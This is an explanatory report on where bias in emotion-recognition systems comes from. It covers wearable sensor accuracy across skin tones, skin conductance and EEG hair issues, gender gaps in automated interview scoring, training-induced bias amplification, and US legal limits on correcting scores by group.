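ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

The angle is calculated from L, the lightness of the skin, and b, how yellow it is. Lower angles mean darker skin, and the angle closely tracks the skin's melanin content. With b at 15, a lightness of 65 gives an angle of 45 degrees and a lightness of 40 gives −34 degrees. Ten of the 28 adults had an average angle below 10 degrees, which the researchers classed as dark.

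The participants sat for 5 minutes, cycled for 40 minutes at four increasing intensities and then rested for 10 minutes. The researchers chose a stationary bicycle to keep the arms fairly still. They compared 30-second averages from each device with those from a chest strap. The table shows the range, in beats per minute, that contained about 95 per cent of each device's errors, and the share of data that went missing for no known reason. It also shows how much of the missing data and of the extreme errors came from participants with dark skin, who made up 36 per cent of the sample.

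| Device | Range of most errors | Unexplained missing data | Missing data from dark skin | Extreme errors from dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | −2.2 to 2.1 | 2% | 50% | 61% |
| Garmin vivosmart 5 | −3.6 to 4.4 | 2% | 33% | 56% |
| SlateSafety BAND V2 | −6.5 to 8.0 | 20% | 85% | 62% |

Skin colour did not predict the size of the error for the Apple or Garmin watch. For the SlateSafety armband, the average error was about 1 beat per minute larger on the darkest skin than on the lightest. No device had an average error above 5 beats per minute at any intensity.

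The missing data are more worrying. If 85 per cent of the armband's lost data came from 36 per cent of the participants, the armband lost nearly half the data from people with dark skin and about 5 per cent from everyone else. The darker group had only ten people, so a few failed sessions could account for much of this difference. Still, SlateSafety sells the armband for monitoring people at work, where missing data could hide a dangerous strain on the heart.

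Mulholland and colleagues also removed the extreme errors before testing for an effect of skin colour. These were only 1 to 3 per cent of the readings, but more than half came from participants with dark skin. The accuracy results therefore describe only the remaining readings. Bent and colleagues found no significant difference in missing data between skin types, but they could check this only for the four consumer devices. The two research devices resample their output or fill gaps to supply one value every second, so users cannot see what is missing. If someone's heart rate jumps from 70 to 90 and back during a gap, a filled-in record may show 70 throughout, and the person will look calm.

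#### What the tests have in common

For healthy people sitting, walking or cycling, the choice of device seems to matter much more than skin tone. At rest, the best and worst devices in the 2020 study differed by 12 beats per minute, while the only clear effect of skin colour on accuracy in the 2025 study was about 1 beat. Bent and colleagues also found that more expensive, newer and more widely sold devices tended to be more accurate. A stress-tracking app could therefore work worse for people with less money even if its sensors were equally accurate on all skin tones.

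In both studies, the device whose errors varied with skin tone was worn on the upper arm instead of the wrist. This may be a coincidence, because the two products also differ from the watches in design and software, and because Mulholland and colleagues cite a study that found an effect of skin tone for a wrist-worn Fitbit. They also cite two studies in which darker skin led to larger errors when people moved their arms more. Neither of the main tests included running or manual work, so a combined effect of dark skin and vigorous movement remains possible.

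There is much less evidence on heart-rate variability. Bent and colleagues found no difference in its accuracy between skin types, but they could calculate it for only one device, the Empatica E4, and only while people sat still. Tattoos can also block the light, and Mulholland and colleagues excluded anyone with a tattoo where a device would be worn.

### Movement that looks like a pulse

When an arm swings, the sensor shifts against the skin and the reflected light it measures changes. If the movement is regular, software can report its rhythm as the pulse, an error known as signal crossover. Someone who walks at 110 steps per minute with a heart rate of 90 may get a reading of 110, which a stress detector could classify as agitation.

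Small movements also cause errors. In the 2020 study, typing raised the error above the resting level in all six devices, and in four of them the error was often nearly as large as during walking. Bent and colleagues write that the devices tended to read too high during walking and too low during typing. But by their formula, a positive error would mean that the device read too low, so the direction is unclear. If their description is correct, a program that compares someone's typing with their walking would exaggerate the difference in heart rate.

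Movement is a particular problem for emotion recognition because emotion makes people laugh, gesture and fidget. Errors are therefore likely to cluster in the moments that interest the developer most. Some devices discard readings when they detect strong movement, which could leave a dataset with more calm moments than lively ones. Movement can also create bias between groups. If a company monitors stress in both its warehouse and its offices, movement will affect the warehouse workers' readings far more.

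Bent and colleagues also found that readings from wearables lagged behind the heart's activity by up to 43 seconds. The delay was sometimes constant and sometimes changed during a recording. Correcting for it did not change their conclusions about skin tone, device or activity. But in a dataset that labels every few seconds of a film, a delay that long could pair the heart's response to a frightening scene with the label for the next scene.

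### Electrodes that measure sweat

An electrodermal activity (EDA) sensor passes a tiny current through the skin between two electrodes, usually on the hand. Sweat conducts electricity, so the current flows more easily when the sweat glands are active. Conductance is the current divided by the voltage. For example, if 0.5 volts produces 2.5 microamperes, the conductance is 5 microsiemens (µS). Researchers distinguish the skin conductance level, which drifts slowly, from skin conductance responses, the brief peaks that follow an event such as a loud noise.

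A skin conductance reading depends on how much of the electrode touches the skin. If half the electrode's area loses contact, the conductance falls by roughly half, and a peak of 0.04 µS shrinks to 0.02 µS. Pressing on the electrode can produce a peak without any emotion. A hot room raises sweating whatever the person feels, and cold hands reduce it. *The Role of Primate Prefrontal Cortex in Bias and Shift* reports a card-sorting experiment in which researchers had to drop some sessions because of movement, cold hands or very low sweating.

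#### Differences between racial groups

Several studies have found lower skin conductance levels and smaller learned fear responses in Black participants than in others. *Whose Signals Are Being Amplified?* (Bradford, DeFalco and colleagues, 2022) lists possible reasons, including the number of active sweat glands, the thickness of the outer skin and the salts in sweat. No study has clearly shown that any of these explains the difference, and many of the studies are decades old and compared broad racial categories without measuring the skin. Bradford and colleagues add that experiences such as racial discrimination can affect the body's response to stress. Part of the difference may therefore reflect real differences in arousal, and correcting for that part would be a mistake.

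The difference may affect the level more than the response. In *Structural inequities contribute to racial/ethnic differences in neurophysiological tone*, a study of people who had experienced trauma, the average level was 0.69 standard deviations lower in Black participants than in White participants. If the levels follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of the White participants were above the Black average. But the study found no significant difference between racial groups in the responses to a threatening signal. In the worked example's terms, this looks like a shifted offset with a similar slope. A program that uses the raw level would tend to rate Black people as calmer, while one that uses only the peaks might not.

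Ethnicity alone does not easily explain the results of other comparisons. *Ethnic Differences in Physiological Responses to Fear Conditioned Stimuli* (Martínez, Franco-Chaves et al., 2014) used the same procedure with 39 people in Puerto Rico and 39 White non-Hispanic people in Massachusetts. The men's responses differed between the two places, but the women's did not. The climates also differ, though a warmer climate alone should have affected both sexes.

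#### How exclusion rules change a sample

Researchers often discard data from non-responders, the people described earlier whose skin conductance barely changes, but they disagree on who counts as one. *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions* reviewed research on learned fear and found that 16 publications, about a third of those examined, excluded non-responders. The smallest peak that counted as a response ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 µS. The rules also differed in which events had to produce a peak and how often. The studies excluded between 0 and 14 per cent of their participants.

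Suppose five people react to the same shock with peaks of 0.005, 0.02, 0.04, 0.2 and 0.6 µS. The average is 0.17 µS. A cut-off of 0.01 µS removes one person and raises the average to 0.22 µS. A cut-off of 0.05 µS removes three people and raises it to 0.4 µS. A program trained only on the two largest peaks would probably miss the other three people's reactions.

Such rules can also exclude more of one group than another. Bradford and colleagues cite *Assessment of skin conductance in African American and Non–African American participants*, an analysis of five samples from studies of learned fear, as clear evidence that researchers discard Black participants' data more often than White participants'. Comparing only the people who remain could understate the difference between the groups, because it leaves out those with the smallest responses.

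Data loss is not always selective in this way. *Adverse Childhood Experiences Underlie Race‐Related Differences in Neural Reactivity to Stress*, a study of stress during brain scans, lacked usable skin conductance data for 70 of its 301 participants, in 63 cases because the signal was too weak relative to the noise. These 70 participants did not differ significantly from the others in exposure to violence, neighbourhood disadvantage or family income.

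A weak signal can come from a faulty recording rather than a trait of the person. *Neural Control of Autonomic Arousal During Threat Anticipation* reports nine non-responders among 69 participants. Six of the nine also had poor recordings from a separate heart measure, and four had moved too much in the scanner. Retesting such people on another day would show whether they are in fact non-responders.

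Bradford and colleagues suggest keeping as many participants as possible and including each person's baseline in the statistical analysis. They warn that this adjustment can also remove real differences that correlate with equipment faults. For a developer, a simpler first step is to train and test the model with and without the weak responders and publish both results.

### Hair between the electrode and the scalp

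The scalp voltages that EEG detects are only millionths of a volt, so each electrode needs a good electrical connection to the skin. Engineers measure the quality of that connection by its impedance, or resistance to alternating current. In most laboratories, a researcher parts the hair under each electrode of a cap and fills the gap with conductive gel or salt solution.

*Systemic Racism in EEG Research* (Choy, Baker and Stavropoulos, 2021) explains why EEG electrodes often fail to make good contact with the scalp through tightly coiled hair, braids or cornrows. The hair does not stay parted, and its volume pushes the cap away from the head. This raises the impedance, and the recording picks up more noise from power lines, screens and the skin itself. The researcher may then discard the recording for failing the laboratory's quality limits. If the researcher keeps it, the brain signal may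 look weaker than it is, and an emotion program could classify a faulty connection as a muted reaction.

Adding gel can create a different fault if it spreads and connects neighbouring electrodes. They then record nearly the same voltage, so the researcher can no longer tell where on the scalp a signal is strongest. Dry electrodes avoid the gel but make noisier recordings. Choy and colleagues cite a study in which dry electrodes needed about five times as many trials as wet ones. Noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of trials, so this corresponds to a little over twice the noise.

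Many people never reach the recording stage. Some laboratories ask people with braids or cornrows to undo them and turn away those who decline. Undoing and redoing a hairstyle can take hours and be expensive. Louis, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Hair me out*, checked the manuals of three popular EEG systems and found no instructions for thick, curly hair and pictures only of people with straight hair. They also note that someone who wears a headscarf may not want to remove it in front of male staff.

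#### How many people are missing

*Generalizability of developmental EEG* (Morales, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 700 articles on research with children, published in six journals between 2011 and 2023. White people made up 78 per cent of the participants whose race was known. Only 28 per cent of the articles reported race, so this figure is uncertain even for children, and it may differ for adults. About 85 per cent of the samples came from North America and Western Europe, so the location of laboratories must explain part of the imbalance.

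Bradford and colleagues describe a survey of more than 200 EEG researchers, about half of whom had recorded fewer than five Black participants in their careers. About 71 per cent had excluded fewer than five people with curly, coiled or very thick hair, while 3 per cent had excluded more than 50. Bradford and colleagues infer that most laboratories recruit too few Black participants, rather than discarding their data afterwards. Hair could still be part of the reason, because researchers may not invite people whose hair they expect to cause a poor recording.

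#### Equal data quality with adapted methods

Some engineers have redesigned the electrodes. One type, called Sevo, clips between cornrows like a barrette and presses against the exposed scalp. This reduced impedance more than tenfold on coarse, curly hair. Braiding takes about 15 to 20 minutes.

Fakorede, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups*, tested a different approach with 17 White adults and 17 adults from underrepresented groups, matched by age and sex. Nine in the second group were Black, six were Asian, one was Hispanic and one was of mixed race. The researchers used only eight electrodes, each with flexible prongs that part the hair, and placed seven of them along the midline of the head. Before each visit, a team member with a background similar to the participant's talked with them about hair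 products, appointments and, if needed, how to braid the hair to keep the midline clear.

The participants listened to 50 sounds, mostly low tones, and pressed different buttons for low and high ones. They did this once sitting and once standing. The researchers discarded 8.3 per cent of the White participants' data and 9.9 per cent of the other group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Posture had a much larger effect. Both groups lost less than 1 per cent of their data when sitting, but 16 and 20 per cent when standing.

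A study, especially a small one, can miss a real difference between two groups, so Fakorede and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. They tested the precision of the brain's response to each kind of sound, and 16 of 18 comparisons passed. When they included only the nine people with textured hair from the second group, 15 passed. The comparisons that failed involved sounds that each person heard only five times.

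The equivalence margin was wide for some comparisons. For the common low tones in the sitting condition, the average measurement error was 0.60 microvolts for White participants and 0.74 for the others. The margin was 1.64 microvolts, so the second group's error could have been more than three times as large and still have counted as equivalent. But the gap was small, and the 90 per cent confidence interval rules out one above 0.45 microvolts.

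The experiment shows that good recordings from both groups are possible, but not which part of the method was responsible. Nobody recorded the same people with an ordinary cap, so it is also unknown how large the gap would have been without the changes. The layout is also unsuitable for emotion studies that compare activity on the left and right sides of the front of the head, because electrodes along the midline cannot measure that difference.

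### From signal quality to emotion scores

Very little of this evidence comes from emotion recognition. Neither of the main wearable studies tried to provoke an emotion or asked participants how they felt, and Fakorede and colleagues tested whether people could tell sounds apart. The sweat research comes closest, because many of its experiments teach people to fear a cue, but these studies usually measure the size of the skin's response, not whether a program labelled the person's emotion correctly. The effect of skin tone or hair on emotion scores is therefore mostly inferred from signal quality.

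The published heart-rate errors allow a rough estimate of how often a program would miss a rise in heart rate or report one wrongly. Suppose a hard interview question raises an applicant's heart rate by 8 beats per minute, and the program reports stress when it measures a rise of at least 4. If the errors before and after the question are independent and follow a bell curve, the program would miss about one such rise in 200 with the spread of errors that Mulholland and colleagues found for the Apple Watch. With the SlateSafety armband, it would miss more than one in five, and it would report stress just as often when the heart rate had not changed. An extra error of 1 beat per minute on dark skin would increase these mistakes somewhat, but much less than choosing the less accurate device would. Lost data would matter more if the program treated a gap as a sign of calm.

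Researchers could measure the effect directly for PPG by showing the same stressful film to people with a wide range of measured skin colours. Each person would wear both a smartwatch and electrodes that record the heart's electrical activity, and researchers would run the same emotion program on both recordings. Both signals come from the same heart, so a difference between the scores could not come from how strongly the person reacted. If the scores differed more often for people with darker skin, the sensor would be responsible. For EEG, researchers could record the same person with an ordinary cap and with adapted electrodes. Sweat is harder to check because researchers have no trusted second instrument to measure the same response.

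## How the sources combine and how to tell them apart

A trained system can combine errors from the people observed, the recording equipment and the annotators, and you cannot tell from its scores which of them caused a gap between two groups. A study of automated job interviews shows how a small gap in the labels can become a much larger one in the predictions.

### A mock job interview

Booth and colleagues tested software that scores recorded interviews. It predicted personality and hireability, not emotion, but emotion-recognition systems use similar features and labels.

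The researchers asked 511 college students, 62 per cent of them women, to answer six interview questions in short videos. At least three trained raters scored each student on hireability, perceived intelligence and five personality traits. The average rating became the ground truth. Software then extracted about 7,900 features per student, including 7,502 about words, 125 about the voice, and 250 about face and body movement. A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, learned to predict the ratings. The researchers always tested it on students left out of its training data.

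They measured the gap between men and women with Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. A negative d means women scored higher. They also simulated an employer who selects the top 10 per cent, and divided the lower of the selection rates for men and women by the higher.

| Trait | Correlation with ratings | Gap in ratings | Gap in predictions | Selection ratio, ratings | Selection ratio, predictions |
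|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 0.43 | −0.11 | −0.37 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Extraversion | 0.47 | −0.09 | −0.49 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Openness | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.39 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.61 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Emotional stability | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.40 | −0.06 | −0.29 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The gap grew for every trait in the table. It also grew for agreeableness, which the model could hardly predict. Comparing correlations, a common check for bias, would not have revealed the problem with hireability, because the predictions correlated with the ratings almost equally for women (0.43) and men (0.44).

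Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80 per cent of another's counts as initial evidence of discrimination, which the employer can rebut by showing that the selection method is relevant to the job. For example, if an employer selects 3 of 50 men and 7 of 50 women, the ratio is 0.43, well below 0.8. The hireability predictions also fail the test, with a ratio of 0.70.

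That failure depends on very few people. The published rates are consistent with an employer selecting about 32 women and 19 men by the ratings, and 36 women and 15 men by the predictions. If the employer instead selected 34 women and 17 men by the predictions, the ratio would be 0.84 and the software would pass. The increase in d is better evidence of a problem because it uses all the students' scores.

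### How gender returns through the voice

The researchers did not give the model the students' gender, but the features included pitch and other properties of the voice that differ between men and women. A model can combine these features to infer a speaker's gender, even if nobody intended it to.

This helps explain why the gap grew. The ratings ranged from 1 to 7, but the predictions only from about 3 to 6, because a model's scores stay close to the average when individual ratings are hard to predict. A model that can infer gender can still reproduce the full difference between men's and women's averages while recovering only part of the differences between individuals, which raises d. If the model had halved every difference, including that one, d would have stayed the same.

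For a well-calibrated model, the spread of the predictions is the spread of the ratings multiplied by r, the correlation between the two. If the model reproduces the average gap in full, then roughly

gap in predictions = gap in ratings / r

For hireability, this gives −0.11/0.43, or −0.26. The narrower spread could therefore account for more than half of the increase, without any new prejudice against men. For openness, the formula gives −0.38, close to the published −0.39. For extraversion, it gives −0.19, compared with the published −0.49, so something else must have contributed. The increase also has a practical effect, since an employer who ranks applicants by these scores would select fewer men.

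In a companion study, *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) removed the gap in the ratings before training. They collected interviews from 733 people and selected 262 men and 262 women with nearly identical hireability ratings. They trained models on different sets of features and repeated each experiment 100 times. In the table, gender predictability is 0.5 if a model can only guess a person's gender and 1 if it can separate men from women perfectly.

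| Features | Correlation with ratings | Gender predictability | Correlation for women minus men | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| All, standardised within each gender | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| All, without the most gendered features | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

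Adding the voice and face to the words raised the correlation by 0.01 but lowered the selection ratio from 0.87 to 0.76. Gender could be predicted almost perfectly from the voice features, yet the model that used only those features had a ratio of 0.87. A model that can infer gender does not necessarily favour one gender, particularly when the ratings it learns from show no gender gap.

If an employer chose 52 of these 524 people at random, the selection ratio would average about 0.82 and would fall below 0.8 nearly half the time. The ratio of 0.76 for all features is therefore only weak evidence of bias. The ratio of 0.52 for the face and movement is much stronger evidence, because it fell below 0.8 in 99 of the 100 trials.

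Standardising the features separately for men and women was meant to hide gender, but it made gender more predictable from the words, raising the score from 0.73 to 0.99. This is probably because most people never use most words. Suppose 10 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men use a certain word. After standardising, the word's value is −0.33 for every woman who doesn't use it and −0.23 for every man who doesn't, so a model can tell their gender from the value.

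### Whether training adds bias

Booth and colleagues' argument that a fixed model cannot itself be a source of bias applies only after training. Several experiments show that developers can change the gap between groups by training the model differently on the same data.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created an artificial bias in collections of small pictures. They divided the pictured objects into two classes and inverted the colours of some pictures. In one setting, they inverted 80 per cent of the pictures in the first class and 20 per cent in the second. A model that reproduced this bias would assign 80 per cent of the inverted test pictures to the first class. If it assigned 90 per cent, it would amplify the bias by 10 percentage points.

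Models usually amplified the bias, but how much depended on how the researchers built and trained them. Very small and very large models amplified it more than medium-sized ones. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the model had learned to recognise inverted colours but not yet the objects. When the researchers swapped the tasks, so that the model had to detect the inversion and the objects formed the groups, early training reduced the bias instead. Amplification therefore seems to occur mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the correct answer.

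Emotion recognition often meets that condition. In the companion interview study, the features predicted gender almost perfectly but correlated with hireability at only 0.46. The pattern is similar for faces. The FairFace program recognises gender with over 92 per cent accuracy, while the seven models that Hosseini and colleagues compared averaged 48 to 62 per cent across seven expressions.

This research does not support a simple rule about how training time affects bias. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) analyses simplified models and predicts that very short training neither amplifies nor reduces bias, whereas Hall and colleagues found the strongest amplification early in training. The theory also predicts that longer training amplifies bias if the model has more parameters than training examples and reduces it if the model has fewer.

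Two studies of facial expressions also held the data constant. Stoychev and Gunes (2022), in *The Effect of Model Compression on Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, shrank models to fit on small devices. On CK+, a laboratory dataset, the original model was 2.4 points more accurate for men than for women. Removing the 10 per cent of its weights closest to zero produced a gap of 15.6 points, and grouping similar weights into 16 shared values produced a gap of 19.8 points. Storing the weights with less precision did not change the gap.

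The cause may be retraining rather than compression. The researchers briefly retrained the models after removing or grouping weights, but not after reducing precision. Removing 40 per cent of the weights also produced a smaller gap (6.2 points) than removing 10 per cent, which would be strange if the missing weights caused it. The test set had only 37 people, so chance could also explain much of the gap. On RAF-DB, which has 3,068 test images, removing weights did not widen the gap.

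Hosseini and colleagues trained their seven models on the same combined data from four web datasets. They scored how much each model's recognition of happy faces differed between racial groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores ranged from 8.2 for POSTER, a model designed for facial expressions, to 17.1 for ViT. Model design may not be the only reason for this gap, because they trained ViT fully but only fine-tuned POSTER, which had already been trained on other data.

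These studies support counting training as a separate source of bias, as Tay and colleagues do. A developer who finds a gap should retrain the model several times with different random starting points before attributing it to the data. If the gap varies greatly between runs, some of it comes from training.

### When the test repeats the annotators' mistakes

A biased model can score well on a test if the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. Suppose a test set has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and half of each group are happy. Annotators label everyone correctly except 100 happy men, whom they label neutral. The table compares a model that copies the annotators' labels with one that labels everyone correctly.

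| Result | Model that copies the annotators | Model that is right about everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women: accuracy against the labels | 100% | 100% |
| Men: accuracy against the labels | 100% | 90% |
| Women: happy people recognised | 100% | 100% |
| Men: happy people recognised | 80% | 100% |

The developer sees only the first two rows, so would choose the biased model. A fairness audit based on the same labels would reinforce that choice by reporting that the correct model is less accurate for men.

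The interview study has the same limitation, because its researchers trained and tested the model on the same raters' judgements. The companion study offers some outside evidence, since hireability ratings correlated at 0.15 with scores on tests of general mental ability and at 0.22 with scores on tests of verbal ability. The raters therefore probably noticed something relevant to work, but with correlations that small, shared prejudice could still explain much of their ratings.

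A developer can uncover the problem with a small set of labels whose errors have a different cause, but not with another thousand labels from the original annotators. If the program is meant to recognise visible expressions, trained coders could mark muscle movements without choosing an emotion. If it is meant to recognise felt emotion, the people in the recordings could report their own feelings. With 100 happy men and 100 happy women, the developer could estimate the 80 per cent in the table to within about 8 percentage points, which is enough to reveal the gap.

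### Designs that isolate one source

To find the source of a gap, a researcher can change one stage and hold the others constant.

| Possible source | What to change | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance or voice | The face or voice | The movement, or the words and way of speaking |
| Annotators | Who labels the recording, or what they believe about the sender | The recording |
| Channel | The camera, microphone or sensor | The performance |
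| Dataset composition | Each group's share of each emotion | The number of images and the mix of emotions |
| Training | The model's design, training time or random start | The recordings and labels |

#### The same movement on different faces

Animation software can copy one person's smile onto many faces. If a program then gives the faces different scores, the difference must come from their appearance or from flaws in the animation. Researchers can check for flaws by asking trained coders to confirm that the smile looks equally strong on every face. Editing photographs, as Denton and colleagues did, keeps the pictures more realistic but makes it harder to change only one thing.

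Shamsaie and Modarressi use synthetic voices for the same purpose in speech. They generated 1,200 of the clips a second time to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. The gaps between groups in synthetic speech fell in much the same order as those in real recordings, with a rank correlation of 0.86. This makes the method more credible but, as they acknowledge, doesn't rule out errors by the single synthesiser they used.

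#### Every annotator group with every sender group

If annotators label only people from their own group, a difference in labels between the groups could come from the people observed or from the annotators. To separate the two, both groups of annotators need to label everyone. Suppose annotators from group A call 10 per cent of group A's neutral faces angry and 25 per cent of group B's. Annotators from group B label the same faces and call 10 per cent of group A's angry and 12 per cent of group B's. The gap is 15 points with group A's annotators and 2 with group B's, so 13 points depend on who does the labelling.

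The remaining 2 points could come from the shape of the faces or from a stereotype that both groups of annotators hold. To separate these explanations, the researcher could show an androgynous face to two sets of annotators and tell one set that it belongs to a man and the other that it belongs to a woman. The face is identical, so only the annotators' beliefs can explain a difference between the two sets of labels. Training one model on each set would show how much of the bias reaches the predictions.

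#### One performance on two devices

Recording the same performance on two devices at once rules out changes in people's behaviour as the cause of any difference between the recordings. Suppose a good camera and a cheap webcam film the same smiles from two groups of people. If the program recognises both groups' smiles equally well from the good camera but not from the webcam, the webcam is responsible. If the gap between the groups is the same on both devices, the cause is more likely to be elsewhere, although both recordings could share a problem such as poor lighting.

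Two cameras can't be in the same place, and a small difference in angle can change how a brow looks. A researcher could avoid this by making one high-quality recording and degrading a copy with software. That works well for compression and blur, but less well for exposure, because software can't fully imitate how a cheap sensor responds to a dark room.

#### Whether each question works alike across groups

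Researchers can also check labels from questionnaires or rating scales by comparing how groups answer one item when their totals on the other items are equal. Suppose four statements measure distress and one of them is "I cried". Among people with the same total on the other three, 60 per cent of women agree that they cried but only 30 per cent of men. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. Including "I cried" in the total would make women score higher than equally distressed men.

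More formal tests of measurement equivalence give each statement its own version of the equation from the first worked example:

xⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼ·θ + eⱼ

Here j is the number of the statement. The researcher fits the equations twice, once with the same offsets and slopes for both groups and once letting them differ. If the second version fits clearly better, at least one statement works differently for the two groups. The researcher can also run the test with annotators in place of statements, to find annotators who score one group unusually high or low.

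These tests compare the statements with each other, so they cannot detect a bias that affects all of them equally. In the companion interview study, raters judged hireability with two statements, one about whether they would recommend hiring the person and one about how well the person would perform. A rater who favoured confident speakers would probably score them higher on both. If only one statement were biased towards a group, the test could show that the two were inconsistent but not which one was biased.

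### Racial gaps without a clear pattern in the labels

These designs could help explain why several studies have found racial gaps in models' predictions, even though Chen and Joo found no consistent racial pattern in the smiles that annotators labelled happy.

Chen and Joo tested race only for happy labels, but some of the gaps concern other emotions. Khan and Stinson, for example, studied predictions of anger, sadness, contempt and disgust. Annotators could still be the cause of these gaps, since Hugenberg and Bodenhausen's experiments with matched faces linked implicit prejudice to seeing anger for longer on Black faces. Researchers could find out whether such a bias also affects training labels by asking dataset annotators from several racial groups to label the same angry expressions, animated onto different faces.

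For happiness, the annotators are a less likely cause. Chen and Joo found that among ExpW faces with a full smile, the share labelled happy varied by only 2.3 points between racial groups. The models that Hosseini and colleagues trained partly on ExpW had racial gap scores of 8.2 to 17.1 for happy faces. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, and Chen and Joo's result depends on OpenFace detecting smiles equally well in every group. Even so, the labels alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

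Dataset composition probably explains part of the differences between racial groups, since White people dominate AffectNet. But when Dominguez-Catena and colleagues gave five racial groups equal numbers of images for each emotion, differences remained, although some may have been noise. For happiness, the most likely remaining causes of these differences are facial appearance, the conditions in which people were photographed and the choice of model.

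Speech data from CREMA-D allow a partial comparison because all the actors performed the same emotions. Ogunnubi and colleagues found that race was only weakly linked to errors overall. For anger, however, race had a larger weight than sex, age or ethnicity (−0.075 in HuBERT and −0.060 in WavLM), with larger errors for speakers who were not White. For neutral speech, the effect ran in the opposite direction (0.080 in both models). This is consistent with a model that confuses anger with neutral speech differently across groups, but the analysis cannot show whether the difference came from the actors, the annotators or the model.

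Lighting and appearance may also combine to produce bias. Suppose a program misses 5 per cent of smiles in bright pictures of both group A and group B. In dark pictures, where the mouth is unclear, it uses race as a shortcut and misses 20 per cent of group A's smiles and 40 per cent of group B's. If 10 per cent of group A's pictures and 40 per cent of group B's are dark, it misses 6.5 and 19 per cent of their smiles overall, a gap of 12.5 percentage points.

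| Change | Smiles missed in group A | Smiles missed in group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 19% | 12.5 |
| Light both groups equally well | 6.5% | 8.5% | 2 |
| Remove the shortcut | 6.5% | 11% | 4.5 |
| Do both | 6.5% | 6.5% | 0 |

Better lighting alone removes 10.5 points of the gap, and removing the shortcut alone removes 8. The two figures add up to more than the whole gap, so the gap can't be divided into a fixed percentage from lighting and the rest from the shortcut. A researcher who tested only one change might also conclude that the other source hardly mattered.

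A direct experiment would copy the same set of smiles onto faces from several racial groups and run several models on bright and dim versions of the images. If the models' results differed between groups in the bright version, that would point to facial appearance as a source of bias. A difference that appeared only in the dim version would suggest that the recording channel was involved. If the difference varied widely between models trained on the same data, that would suggest that the training process also played a part. Repeating the experiment with models trained on racially balanced data would show how much the racial composition of the training data contributes.

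### Correcting scores by group

If researchers know that software rates men 0.3 points too low for hireability, the obvious remedy is to add 0.3 to every man's score, which would make the averages correct. If men's scores rose too little as their hireability increased, they would need a different multiplier from other groups' scores.

In US hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Some psychologists had promoted scoring people relative to their own group in the 1980s, but critics objected that this was reverse discrimination. Booth and colleagues conclude that facial-expression software used in US hiring cannot take skin colour into account to compensate for its errors on dark skin.

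The same Act also lets applicants challenge a selection method that disadvantages their group without good reason. A presidential order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority but did not repeal the law. An employer can therefore face a claim because the software selects too few men, and still be forbidden to correct the men's scores.

The ban on adjusting scores does not list disability, and the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations. An applicant with facial palsy could, for example, ask for an interview that software does not score.

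The main legal alternative is to change the system in the same way for everyone, such as by removing features that reveal gender. In the companion study, removing these features eliminated the difference in accuracy between men and women but lowered the correlation with the ratings from 0.46 to 0.38. If an employer selected the top 10 per cent, the average rating of those selected would fall from about 0.81 to 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. The real loss in quality could be smaller if some of the lost accuracy came from copying the raters' prejudices.

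Better lighting instructions, more varied training data and more careful labels also apply to everyone, and they need not reduce accuracy. A camera that sets its exposure by the brightness of each face is less clearly lawful. It applies the same rule to every applicant, but brightness depends partly on skin colour, and Booth and colleagues interpret the law as also forbidding indirect measures of group membership.

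Checking whether any of these changes worked still requires knowing which groups people belong to. Hall and colleagues point out that developers need this information even to choose the training settings that amplify bias least. An employer would therefore have to collect applicants' gender and race for the audit but keep that data out of the scoring.
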